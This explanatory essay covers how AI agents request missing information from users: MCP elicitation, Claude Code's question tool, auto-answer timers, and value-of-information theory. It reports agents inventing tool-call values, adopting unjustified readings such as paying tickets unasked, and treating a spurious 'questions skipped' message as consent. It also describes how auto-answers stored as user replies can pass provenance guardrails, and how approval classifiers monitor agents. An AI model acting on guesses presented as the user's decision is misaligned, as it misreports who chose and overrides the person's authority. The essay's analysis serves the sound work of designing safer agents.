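# How AI agents ask people for missing information, and why a model cannot safely answer for them

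## What an input request is, and what counts as answering it automatically

An input request is a pause in which an AI agent asks a person for information that it needs but does not have. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to check in with a human. The agent acts through tool calls. In a tool call, the model names a piece of software, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment system, and supplies the values it needs to run. The software returns a result, which the model uses to decide on the next step.

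Suppose a person types to such an agent, "Book me a flight to the conference." The message contains no dates, no budget, and nothing about whether a low price matters more than a short journey. But the agent has to fill in the booking tool's fields for a departure date, a return date and a payment card, and pick one of dozens of flights that differ in price and length.

The task is underspecified. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a query underspecified when the query and the available context together do not determine one intended sequence of actions. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of language, so the flight request can be underspecified even if every word of it is clear. Underspecification depends as much on what the agent can see as on what the person wrote. The same request would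 be enough for an agent that could see a half-finished itinerary with the dates, the card and the preferred flight already in it.

Protocols for agents already have a name for the pause when more information is needed. *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum about a standard for communication between agents, gives the example of a user who wants a flight from New York to San Francisco. The booking agent changes the task's status to "input-required" and asks how many people are travelling. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to data and tools, has a nearly identical label for the interim result that a server returns when it needs more information. That label is broader than "input request", because the missing information may come from a person or a model. But according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, a server can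 ask for a user's confirmation and a model's completion at the same time and receive a separate answer to each.

### Three kinds of gap

An agent can look up much of the information it lacks at the start of a task, and asking a person for it would only waste their attention. For example, an agent arranging a trip to a conference can find the host city, the opening date and the airlines that fly there.

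Other values are known only to the person, so an agent cannot find them by searching longer. The traveller may have to be home by Thursday for a reason that isn't on any calendar, or may have two cards and want the employer's card charged for this trip.

An agent may also need to ask about preferences and priorities, such as whether saving money matters more than saving time. These differ from a date or a card because the person may not have settled them yet. A traveller may never have weighed money against time until the agent shows that the cheap flight saves $300 and adds nine hours, so the question prompts a decision. A model that guesses an unsettled priority is predicting a decision the traveller hasn't made, rather than guessing a fact about their life, such as which dates they are free.

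An agent needs to make an input request only for values that the person alone holds or preferences that the person alone can settle. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It says that an agent can research many gaps for itself, while others are questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle", and that the challenge is to train models to tell them apart. Anthropic's example shows how easily the two can be confused. Claude submits receipts from a business trip, the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and Claude does not know the cap. The cap is in an expense policy on the company's shared drive, so Claude could look it up. Claude asks the user whether it should open the drive, which is close to a request for permission, although missing information prompted it.

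Developers can also decide in advance which information must come from the user. *User Input*, a documentation page for the agent framework Agno, shows how to list the fields of a tool that the user must fill in. In its example, the agent writes the subject and body of an email from the conversation and pauses for the user to enter the recipient's address. A flight-booking tool built this way could let the agent fill in the destination and require the traveller to enter the dates and card details. It would be harder to capture whether the traveller cares more about price or time, because that is usually a rule for choosing among bookings rather than a field in one.

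The same difference appears in the mistakes agents make. If the flight agent invents a departure date, it commits what She and colleagues call parameter-level misalignment, because the value traces back to nothing that the user wrote or that a tool returned. If it takes "book me a flight" to mean "book me the cheapest flight", every value in the tool call may come from a real search result, but the agent's reading of the request is unjustified. They call this interpretation-level misalignment. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets, though "handle" could also have meant rejecting the requests or notifying the user. An unjustified reading is probably harder to spot than an invented date, since the resulting action looks well formed.

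### Input requests and approval requests

In an approval request, an agent pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse an action it has already chosen. This can look much like an input request on the screen, and the software may handle both in one place. In Anthropic's toolkit for building on Claude, the same function runs when Claude tries to use a tool that no rule has approved and when it asks a clarifying question. In Agno, a person provides data when asked for user input, but only approves or rejects the tool call when asked for confirmation.

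This difference is decisive for automation because someone can write down a standard for approvals before any particular action comes up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that sends tool calls through a second model, a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar arrangement in the code editor VS Code, where a language model judges each tool call and passes those it does not approve to the user. Microsoft warns that the judge can make mistakes, but outsiders can measure those mistakes against the standard. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it could swap a plainly dangerous command into a test session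 and check whether the human and the classifier stopped it.

A second model can't check an answer to "Does price matter more to you than travel time?" the way it can check whether a command is destructive. The correct answer is whatever this traveller wants, and the agent asked in order to find that out. The second model can consider what most travellers want, or what this one chose last year, but neither shows what this traveller wants now. Once the traveller has replied "under $500 and home by Thursday night", a model can judge flights against that reply.

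The line between asking for permission and asking for input is not always clear. A request to approve a $900 ticket can also reveal a preference, since the traveller may refuse because the fare is too high. A reviewer checking only for harm might well approve the ticket. Anthropic's toolkit accommodates such cases by letting the person approve an action with changes, or block it and steer Claude towards an alternative. An answer to a request for input, in turn, does not amount to permission. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, another agent program, a user's reply that they are ready for the agent to recheck a step does not prove authentication, permission or successful completion.

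Several products now have separate controls for pausing to ask permission and pausing to ask a question. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has one option that lets it act without asking permission, though it still stops at decision points, and another that suppresses clarifying questions so that it has to decide for itself. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a "Bypass Approvals" level, at which the agent runs every tool unchecked but still waits when it has a blocking question, and an "Autopilot" level, at which it resolves the question on its own. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* puts Claude Code's tool for asking the user questions on a short list of things that no permission mode approves automatically, not even the one that skips nearly all other checks. A later copy of the same documentation adds that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying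 questions, unless the user's prompt or a stored set of instructions relies on them. Software can therefore leave questions for the user to answer and still lead the agent to ask fewer of them.

### When no one replies

The flight agent asks about price and time, and the traveller is asleep. Four things can happen.

The agent can wait. Anthropic's toolkit lets a question stay pending indefinitely, and a developer can save the session, shut the process down and resume it when the reply arrives. Waiting avoids answering on the person's behalf, but the fare may rise overnight, and all work that depends on the answer stops. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, gives that stoppage as the reason for wanting a timer.

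The software can use a pre-supplied answer, which the person gave earlier and the software looks up when the question arises. The traveller's settings file might contain the line "cheapest flight with at most one stop". The line may be out of date, or it may fit a weekend trip better than a conference, but the traveller wrote it. Editors do the same for approvals when they save an "always allow" rule. *Spike* (2026), a developer's note, describes how a hook in Claude Code, a small program that runs before a tool call, can answer a question in the user's place. The hook delivers a pre-supplied answer if it reads the settings file, but only a prediction if it uses a language model to work out what the user would probably say. The agent may have no way to tell which it received.

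The agent can proceed on a stated assumption, a guess that it declares first. It might write: "You have not said whether price or time matters more. I am assuming price, and I have put a seat on hold until noon." The guess may be wrong, but the agent presents it as its own, and the traveller can overrule it on waking if the hold has not run out. A guess that the agent does not disclose is not a stated assumption. If the agent also never asked, the guess is not an auto-answer either.

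Finally, the agent can receive an auto-answer, where a timer, a default or a model supplies "price" in place of the traveller's reply. Microsoft says VS Code's Autopilot "responds automatically to questions that would otherwise block progress". *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) concluded that it "acts as a proxy for user decision-making". Claude Code's question dialogs also used to continue by themselves, until Anthropic changed them to wait unless the user opts into an idle timeout. If a timeout returns whichever option is selected, the agent gets a choice that may reflect only the order of the list.

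Of these four, only the auto-answer presents a guess as the person's decision. Waiting involves no guess, a pre-supplied answer is the person's own, and a stated assumption is labelled as the agent's. A model might produce the same word, "price", for a stated assumption and for an auto-answer, but the record would read "the agent assumed price" in the first case and "the user chose price" in the second. Once the guess is recorded as the user's choice, the agent has little reason to ask again, to prefer a refundable fare, or to mention the matter in its summary. Later safety checks may fail too. The guardrail that She and colleagues built allows an action when its elements trace back to the user's request or to the history of earlier tool calls. If the software stored an auto-answer in that history as the user's reply, the action could be traced to it, and the guardrail might allow a guess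 it would otherwise have stopped.

A fault in Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, is a pure example of this. DevinBaillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reported that agents sometimes received the line "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when the user had skipped nothing. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and traced it to dropped connections. The agents could not tell the line from a real skip, and by default they treated it as consent. The line contained no guess about the user's preferences, only a false report that the user had decided to let the agent continue. The staff said that from version 3.10 the question stays open instead.

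### The claim under test

A language model will produce an answer to almost any question, so the claim that no one can answer an input request automatically is literally false. The narrower claim worth testing is that a model's answer lacks the person's information and authority. Information is what the person knows or wants that the agent cannot see, such as a traveller's reason for being home by Thursday. Authority is the right to decide. The traveller pays for the ticket and takes the flight, so the choice between price and time belongs to the traveller, even when a model guesses it correctly.

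An agent can have information or authority without having both. A traveller who says "you pick" authorises the agent to choose but gives it no information. If the agent has a record of ten earlier bookings, it has some information to go on, but it still needs authority to choose for this trip.

A person who switches on Autopilot has, to some extent, delegated the decisions that follow, which weakens the part of the claim about authority. The extent of that delegation is less clear. The warning that Microsoft shows on first use comes with a caution about destructive actions that run without confirmation, and a user could accept that risk without meaning to hand over every matter of taste. Delegation also does not give the agent the information it lacks. GitHub advises against using its own autopilot mode for open-ended work, and says that vague instructions or tasks full of nuanced judgment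 calls may produce changes that the user did not expect and cannot use without rework.

Even if the claim is true, a model will sometimes guess correctly. When a traveller has a firm preference between two options, a coin toss matches it half the time, and a model with the booking history may do much better. If a mistake would do little harm, or the traveller can cancel free of charge, guessing may be better than phoning them at three in the morning. The standard way to choose between guessing and asking is to estimate the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns the answer before it acts. Experiments can measure how often a model's guesses match people's own answers, and a high rate of agreement would count against the part of the claim about information. It would not settle the part about authority, because a good guess does not mean that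 the traveller made the choice or delegated it.

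## How specifications and products build the question and the answer

An agent cannot see whether the traveller made a choice. It receives the answer as data from another program, and the people who design that program decide which questions the agent can ask, what form an answer can take, and whether the agent can tell a refusal from no reply.

The Model Context Protocol includes a published design for asking such questions, called elicitation. In the protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, such as an airline's booking system. A client is the program on the person's side that connects the agent to those tools, such as a chat application or a code editor.

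### One question about a flight

Suppose the agent calls the airline's booking tool with a destination and the conference dates. The server finds two suitable flights, one of which saves $300 and adds nine hours. It has no basis for choosing, so in place of a booking it returns an interim result labelled "input_required", with an elicitation request inside. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, the request must include a message telling the person why the server needs the information. If the client is to show a form, the request also needs a schema, which describes the fields and value types that the answer may contain. For the flight, the result might look like this:

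```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "trip": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Two flights fit your dates. Please help us choose.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "priority": {
              "type": "string",
              "title": "What matters more?",
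              "enum": ["price", "time"]
            },
            "home_by": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
            "max_price": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 }
          },
          "required": ["priority", "home_by"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client turns the schema into a form. The specification leaves the form's appearance to the client, but the client must show which server sent the question, offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and let the person review and change the entries before sending them. The traveller picks price, enters Thursday's date and sets a limit of $500. The client then repeats the original tool call and attaches the answers:

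```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "trip": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": {
        "priority": "price",
        "home_by": "2026-11-12",
        "max_price": 500
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server can now book the flight, or return another request if it still lacks something. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) ends the first call when the server returns the question and treats the repeated call as a new one, so no connection has to stay open while the traveller thinks. The server can also include a block of data called requestState, which the client must send back unchanged and may not inspect. Any copy of the server can use that block to continue the booking without having stored anything about the traveller.

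The question here comes from the airline's server, so a programmer may have written it long before the trip. The agent's model doesn't have to detect that information is missing.

A form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no values, and lists from which the person picks one or several items. The server can set a minimum and maximum for a number or the length of a text, and can require an email address, a web address, a date, or a date with a time. The specification excludes nested data to keep forms simple for the people who fill them in. A form therefore can't hold a list of passengers with a name and a meal for each. The server would need a separate field for each passenger's meal.

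The same restriction applies to preferences. "The cheaper flight, unless it adds more than five hours" is a clear instruction, but it does not fit a choice between "price" and "time". The server could offer a text box, but it would then need software that can interpret the sentence, whereas an ordinary program can act on "price".

### Accept, decline and cancel

Every reply carries one of three actions. "Accept" means the person explicitly approved and submitted the form. "Decline" means the person explicitly refused, for example by clicking "No". "Cancel" means the person dismissed the question without choosing, perhaps by closing the window or pressing Escape. The Model Context Protocol also uses "cancel" when a browser fails to load, so a "cancel" reply doesn't always mean the person saw the question.

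Each action calls for a different next step. If the traveller declines to rank price against time, the server can instead show both flights and let the traveller pick one. If the traveller closed the window while running for a train, the server can ask again that evening. A server that confused declines with cancels would stop asking people who had not refused, or keep asking people who had. The worst mistake is to treat either as an acceptance, because the booking then goes ahead on a choice that nobody made. The fault in Cursor was similar, because it treated a dropped connection, which is closer to a cancel than to a decline or an acceptance, as permission to continue.

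Programmers can easily lose the distinction. The Model Context Protocol's Python documentation includes a sample server that asks who a briefing is for and repeats the question whenever the reply has no content. Declines and cancels typically arrive without content, so a person who refuses to name an audience gets the question again. The sample is a short teaching example, but people do copy such examples into their own code.

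The protocol has no fourth action for a question that nobody answered. A server must not assume that the client will ever reply. It may also stop accepting a reply, because the specification recommends that servers put a short expiry time inside requestState so that nobody can reuse an old copy. But if a traveller leaves a question open overnight and answers at breakfast, the server might reject the reply, and the booking would have to start again.

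### Why the card number does not go in the form

The airline also needs a payment card. The server can use a form to find out whether to charge the traveller's own card or the employer's, but not to collect the card number. The specification forbids servers to use forms for passwords, payment credentials, or access tokens and API keys (secret strings that give a program access to a service). The client can read everything a person types into a form, so a secret could end up in the model's context or in a log file. Names and email addresses are less sensitive, and the specification allows servers to request them and lets the person decide whether to give them.

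For secrets, the server sends a web address instead of a schema. The client must show the full address and open it only with the person's explicit consent. It must not fetch the page in advance, and must open it where neither the client nor the model can read it. The traveller types the card number into the airline's own page, and the server stores it under the traveller's identity.

The client replies "accept" here too, but this means only that the traveller agreed to open the page. They may have closed it without paying. To find out, the client repeats the tool call, and the server either finishes the booking or returns another request for input.

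This route also has the specification's strictest rule about who answers. The Model Context Protocol explains the rule with an example attack. Alice asks a server to connect to an outside service, gets a link for granting permission, and tricks Bob into opening it. Bob believes he is connecting his own account, but the server attaches his access to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server must verify that the user who opens the page is the user who started the request, for example by comparing the account in the browser's login cookie with the account behind the request. For forms, the specification requires servers to tie each request to a client and a user identity, but it doesn't require a comparable check when someone answers.

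### What changed between June 2025 and July 2026

Elicitation first appeared in the Model Context Protocol in June 2025, with a warning that its design might still change. The design did change. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the additions made that November, and its *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the July release replaced.

| | June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
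| How the question reaches the client | Server sends it during the tool call | Server sends it during the tool call | Server returns it as an interim result |
| Secrets such as passwords | Servers may not request them | Through a web address only | Through a web address only |
| Lists | One choice | One or several choices | One or several choices |
| Default values for text, numbers and lists | No | Yes | Yes |
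| Client must name the server and allow review | Recommended | Required | Required |
| How the client learns that the person has finished on the web page | Does not apply | Optional notice from the server | By repeating the call |

The row on client duties matters most for who answers. In June 2025 the specification only recommended that applications let people review and modify their responses. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) made this a requirement for forms, and the July 2026 version kept it. However, the June 2025 list of security measures advised clients to limit how often servers could send requests, and the July 2026 list no longer includes this.

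The Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) attributes the July redesign to a practical problem with the old arrangement, which needed a connection that stayed open while the server waited. That is awkward for a service that runs many interchangeable copies of a server, none of which keeps a record of earlier calls. The database company Supabase runs its server this way. Its head of product wrote in the same announcement that the company had long planned to support elicitation, but that doing so had not been easy. Supabase wants to use it to confirm the price of a new project, or a query that would delete data. These are requests for approval, so the same form can be used to ask for approval as well as for missing information.

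Four days earlier, the Agent Client Protocol (2026) had declared the same two routes stable. This standard connects agents to the applications people use them in, and it uses forms for non-sensitive information and web addresses for the rest. It kept an optional notice that the person has finished on the web page, a notice the Model Context Protocol was about to drop.

### How Claude Code asks

In Claude Code the model writes the question itself, by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* sets narrow limits on the call. Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Every question has a short header of at most 12 characters and a switch that lets the user select several options. Every option has a label and a description. An application can also request previews, such as a small mock-up of each page layout, for choices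 that are easier to judge by eye. Claude's version of the flight question might be:

```json
{
  "questions": [
    {
      "question": "What matters more for this trip?",
      "header": "Priority",
      "options": [
        {
          "label": "Lower price",
          "description": "Saves $300 and adds nine hours"
        },
        {
          "label": "Shorter journey",
          "description": "Costs $300 more"
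        }
      ],
      "multiSelect": false
    }
  ]
}
```

The application can display the question however its developer likes, but it cannot add questions of its own. It returns the original questions and an object that pairs each question's text with the label the user selected, or with several labels for multiple selection.

A free-text answer takes some extra work from the developer. Anthropic suggests showing an additional choice called "Other" and returning whatever the user typed, rather than the word "Other". The traveller's answer could then be:

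```json
{
  "answers": {
    "What matters more for this trip?":
      "Lower price, unless it gets me home after Thursday night"
  }
}
```

Claude receives the sentence where it would otherwise find a label. Unlike the airline's server, Claude can interpret a condition like this, so accepting one has little downside. Anthropic's sample program passes on anything the user types, and one of its examples is "i don't know". That may be the most accurate answer available when the person has not settled on a priority.

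In a newer copy of the documentation, Anthropic describes one more field, for a user who dismisses the questions and types a general reply. Claude then gets that reply instead of separate answers. A traveller who no longer plans to attend the conference can say so without choosing between two flights.

Subagents, which are helper agents that Claude starts to handle part of a job, cannot use the tool. A subagent that discovers a missing preference halfway through its work therefore cannot ask the user about it directly.

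Anthropic's team reached this design on the third attempt. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, writes that Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but answering them seemed to take longer than necessary. The team first added a list of questions to the tool that Claude uses to present a finished plan. This confused Claude, because the same call had to contain both a plan and questions about it. If the user's answers contradicted the plan, it was unclear whether Claude should call the tool again.

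In the second attempt, the tools stayed the same and Claude was told to write its questions in a fixed text format, such as bullet points with the alternatives in brackets. The application would convert the text into buttons. Claude usually followed the format, but it sometimes added sentences, left out options or dropped the structure entirely, any of which could break the conversion.

A dedicated tool solved both problems. Claude could now ask a question as a separate step at any point, and its work paused until the user answered. The tool also let the team prompt for structured output and ensure that Claude offered several options. The post gives no figures for how often the text format failed or how much time the tool saves, so it is better evidence of why the designers made the change than of how much they gained. Shihipar doubts that this is the tool's final form.

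### Who writes the question

The *Ask User Tool* in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also offers two to four options, but it has separate question types for free text and for yes or no. The agent framework LangChain has types for text, one choice and several choices. According to LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, the two choice types always include an "Other" option, whereas an application built on Anthropic's toolkit can leave it out. Experiments are needed to find out whether an "Other" option changes people's answers.

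In all three tools, the model chooses what to ask and which options to offer. If Claude wrongly treats price and time as the only considerations, it offers the traveller only those two. In Agno, by contrast, developers mark in advance the typed fields that the user must fill in, so the agent can't skip the question of an email recipient's address or supply the address itself. But developers have to foresee what information will be missing, and they are unlikely to foresee a traveller's reason to be home by Thursday.

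The Agent2Agent protocol's "input-required" state applies to a whole task and shows only that work has stopped for lack of information. Because the protocol connects agents to one another, the question may well reach another agent first. The state alone does not show whether that agent consulted anyone before replying.

### Answers the person gave earlier

People would soon tire of typing the same details for every booking, and the web-address route already avoids some of that repetition. The traveller enters a secret once, the server stores it under their identity, and later requests reuse the traveller's own answer without another question.

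For forms, the specification is less explicit. The Model Context Protocol describes the client as gathering information "from the user or other sources", but that phrase also covers requests for a model's output and for the locations of files, so it only weakly supports answering a traveller's question from a settings file. The client must also let people review their responses, which suggests a safer arrangement where it fills in the traveller's saved answers and shows them the form before sending it. The traveller can then check the form quickly and correct anything out of date.

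When nobody is there to check the answer, using stored data is easiest to defend if the traveller entered it for this purpose and it answers the server's question. A saved frequent-flyer number meets both conditions on nearly every trip. A saved rule such as "cheapest flight with at most one stop" also meets them if both of today's flights have one stop, and a simple program can apply it to pick the cheaper one. That choice follows the traveller's own rule, even if they might regret the cheaper flight's nine extra hours.

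A lookup can come back empty. If the settings file doesn't say when the traveller must be home, the program finds nothing and has to ask, wait or stop, while a model given the same file and question will usually make up a plausible date. Someone can also check where a stored value came from, and the traveller can edit it once for all future trips. A date the model made up can't be corrected this way because it has no source.

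The two can also mix. Suppose a model reads the line about cheap flights, infers that the traveller wrote it with holidays in mind, and picks the faster flight for a conference. That choice is a prediction, even though it started from the traveller's own words.

Elicitation gained default values for most kinds of field in November 2025. The server's developer chooses these values. The specification describes them as sensible starting points and recommends that clients pre-fill the form with them. An airline could preselect the option that earns it more. If the traveller looks at the form and submits it, the result counts as the traveller's answer, though nobody can tell from the reply whether they considered the option or just pressed the button. If a program submits the form without anyone looking at it, the default becomes an auto-answer.

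### What a schema check proves

When the reply about the flight arrives, the server can check it against the schema to confirm that the priority is "price" or "time", that "home_by" contains a date, and that the limit is not negative. This check catches typing errors and broken programs, and the specification recommends that both sides perform it. But "price" passes whether the traveller chose it, a script copied it from a file, or a model guessed it. It would also pass if a timer submitted it, like the sixty-second timer that Claude Code's question dialogs once had.

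In the Model Context Protocol, the reply to an elicitation request contains only an action and the content, and the protocol defines no field for who or what filled in the form. It does more to establish the origin of other data. Servers must treat a returned requestState as something an attacker may have altered, and if it affects access or the server's decisions, they must protect it with a cryptographic check that detects tampering. When a server requests text from a model through the protocol, the example reply includes the name of the model that wrote it.

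The Model Context Protocol deprecated its official route for requesting a model's text in July 2026 and advises servers to contact model providers directly. A server that needs a model's guess about the traveller can therefore request one itself and treat it as a guess. If the server instead sends the question to the traveller and the client passes it to a model without disclosing this, the server receives a guess that it can't distinguish from the traveller's own answer.

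The specification comes close to requiring a person. It describes elicitation as a way to request information from users, and it defines "accept" as the user's explicit approval. A client must also let users review and modify their responses to a form before sending them. On any ordinary reading, a client that submitted a model's answer without showing it to the user would break that last rule. But the specification does not directly ban automatic replies, and it only recommends that clients add "user approval controls". It also gives the server no way to detect a breach.

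Developers can already answer elicitation requests without showing a form. Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput* describes the output a Claude Code hook uses to accept or decline a request and supply the content. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, written for Ruby, describes a client that fulfils such requests automatically once a developer has registered code to handle them. That code might open a form and wait for the traveller, or it might return "price" every time. The server receives the same kind of reply either way. Automatic replies have legitimate uses, such as testing a server or supplying a saved address.

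AskUserQuestion has the same weakness. A hook that allows the call must also return the answers. Anthropic tells developers to collect them through their own interface, but a hook could make them up and return an identical object. Anthropic is stricter about some other tools. The developer of a tool on a Model Context Protocol server can mark it as requiring user interaction, and then no hook can skip its approval prompt, even if the hook supplies input. Anthropic says this is because Claude Code "can't confirm the hook collected the interaction the tool needs". Claude Code can't confirm this for a hook that answers AskUserQuestion either, but Anthropic accepts that risk.

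When nobody is there to answer, a developer can save the session and wait instead of inventing one. Claude Code keeps the saved session for 30 days by default, and a hook can postpone the question again each time the application resumes the session. Postponing works only in non-interactive runs, and only if Claude has made no other tool call in the same turn.

These documents show what the rules are and what the software makes possible, but not how many clients follow the rules or how often a program replies in a person's place. A log that keeps only the reply would not show whether a person or a program gave it. Designers could add a label to each answer, such as "typed by the user", "saved in March" or "predicted by a model", and an agent could then book a refundable fare whenever an answer was labeled as predicted. The server would still depend on the client to label answers truthfully.

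## What theory says about guessing instead of asking

Suppose the airline's server receives the answer "price", accurately labelled as a model's prediction made with 70% confidence. The server can book the cheap flight on that basis or require the traveller's own answer. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, compares these options by weighing the value of information against the burden of asking.

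### What an answer is worth

In exact terms, the value of information is the expected utility of the best act chosen after hearing the answer, minus that of the best act chosen now. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Expected utility is the average over all possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea, which goes back to the 1960s, to agents that must either ask or act. In their notation θ is what the person wants, b is the agent's belief (the probability it gives to each θ), a is an act, q is a question, y is a possible reply, and b_y is the belief after hearing that reply:

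```
V(b)   = max over a of  Σθ b(θ) · U(θ, a)
VoI(q) = Σy p(y | q, b) · V(b_y)  −  V(b)
```

The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts on its present belief.

Suppose a traveller prefers a low price with probability 0.7 and a short journey with probability 0.3. The right flight is worth 100. A cheap flight is worth 0 to someone who wanted to save time, while a fast flight is still worth 40 to someone who wanted to save money. On average, booking the cheap flight yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and booking the fast one yields 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58, so the cheap flight is the better guess. An agent that asks first and gets a true answer always books the right flight, which yields 100. The answer is therefore worth 100 − 70 = 30.

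If the agent is 98% sure that the traveller prefers the cheap flight, guessing yields an average of 98 and the traveller's answer is worth only 2. But suppose a traveller who needs the fast flight would miss a court hearing because of the nine extra hours, so wrongly choosing the cheap one scores −1,000. Guessing then yields 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78, and the answer is worth 22 with the same confidence.

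| Probability of "price" | Best guess, ordinary trip | Value of the answer | Best guess, court hearing at risk | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Fast, 70 | 30 | Fast, 70 | 30 |
| 0.70 | Cheap, 70 | 30 | Fast, 58 | 42 |
| 0.95 | Cheap, 95 | 5 | Cheap, 45 | 55 |
| 0.98 | Cheap, 98 | 2 | Cheap, 78 | 22 |

With the hearing at risk, the person's answer is worth more when the agent is 95% confident than when it is 50% confident. At 50%, the agent books the fast flight, which is tolerable even if wrong. At 95%, the cheap flight is narrowly the better bet, but it carries a one-in-twenty chance of missing the hearing. An agent that asks only when its confidence is below 90% would therefore skip the question when it matters most. Dong and colleagues tested agents that used such thresholds and found that the best threshold varied with the task and the penalty for asking.

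*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes in the penalty for asking the interruption, the delay while work waits, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. If a daytime message carries a penalty of 5 points and a 3 a.m. phone call carries 40, an agent that is 70% confident in its guess should send the message on an ordinary trip, but it shouldn't make the call. If the hearing is at risk, it should wake the traveller even at 95% confidence.

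All of this depends on the agent's estimates. In Dong and colleagues' method, the language model estimates its own belief, imagines the possible replies, and estimates its belief again after each. Across four tasks (two guessing, one flight and one shopping), the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when each question in the guessing tasks deducted 0.2 points, an agent using the method scored −0.96, while one that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs that followed this rule would not, on average, score lower than one that never asked, so the model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

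A traveller's agent seems more likely to make the opposite error and undervalue the question, because the information it lacks can also be what it needs to estimate the question's value. If its model includes only price and time, it leaves out the possibility that the traveller has decided to skip the conference. The agent also can't enter −1,000 for the missed hearing unless it knows about the hearing.

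### What a generated answer adds

An agent might try to gain those 30 points without disturbing anyone, by having a model reply in the traveller's place. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, rules this out when the model has only the data that the agent already has. Let D be that data, including the model's training, the traveller's message and any booking history, and let Z be the generated answer. Z depends on the traveller's preference θ only through D, and so

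```
I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; D)
```

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The generated answer cannot contain more information about the traveller than the data did. If an agent has already taken full account of D, the answer should not change its belief.

In the flight example, the belief is 70% "price" before the model replies. It should still be 70% afterwards, whichever word the model produces, so the reply has a value of zero. Acting on it can even do harm. If the model draws its answer in proportion to its own belief, it produces "price" with probability 0.7 and "time" with probability 0.3. An agent that books accordingly gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 58 = 66.4 on average, less than the 70 it would get by always booking the cheap flight.

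Dong and colleagues' method also uses imagined replies, but it uses them correctly. It weights both "price" and "time" by their probabilities, so the average belief after the two imagined replies is still the 70% it started from. The error is to treat one imagined reply as something the traveller said.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a version of the inequality for language models. The result covers any procedure that queries a fixed model repeatedly without outside sources, whether through one long chain of reasoning or many separate attempts. So if five copies of a model all reply "price", their agreement shows that the model is consistent but adds no evidence about the traveller.

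The paper also derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no general pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If the traveller must be home by one of 14 equally likely dates, and the model has no information about which, the formula gives an error rate of at least 74%. A plain guess would be wrong 93% of the time. For a choice between two options, the minimum is zero, so the formula doesn't show how well a model might guess between price and time.

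Preferences also follow patterns. Many people prefer lower fares, and someone who took the cheapest flight on ten earlier trips may well do so again. The inequality limits a prediction to the information in the data, and only a comparison with people's own answers can show how much information that is. The limit applies to the combined data of everyone involved, so a replying model that can read a calendar the agent cannot may give the agent new information, though the agent would learn as much by reading the calendar itself.

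### More reasoning on the same data

The inequality assumes that whoever holds the data can extract everything in it, which no real program does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages that describe a plan. In the mathematical sense, the messages already contain the plan, but it is of no use until someone decrypts them. The paper proposes a measure of information that accounts for limited computing power, and by that measure computation can create usable information.

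AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games, without any human examples. By classical measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because its rules and training method are short and simple to describe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call that conclusion plainly wrong in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and computation can increase that amount.

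This is a good reply to the data-processing argument. A quick look at ten old bookings might show only that the traveller usually flies cheaply. A longer analysis might show that they paid more every time a trip ended on a weekday evening, which could raise the probability of "time" for this trip from 30% to 80% without asking a question. An agent should do that analysis before asking anyone.

But the rules of a board game determine which moves are good, and a coded message determines its own content. Ten old bookings don't determine whether there is a court hearing this Thursday. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same distinction between consequences already implicit in fixed data, which a deeper search can expose, and new input, which has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification. Asking the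 traveller is an observation in this sense.

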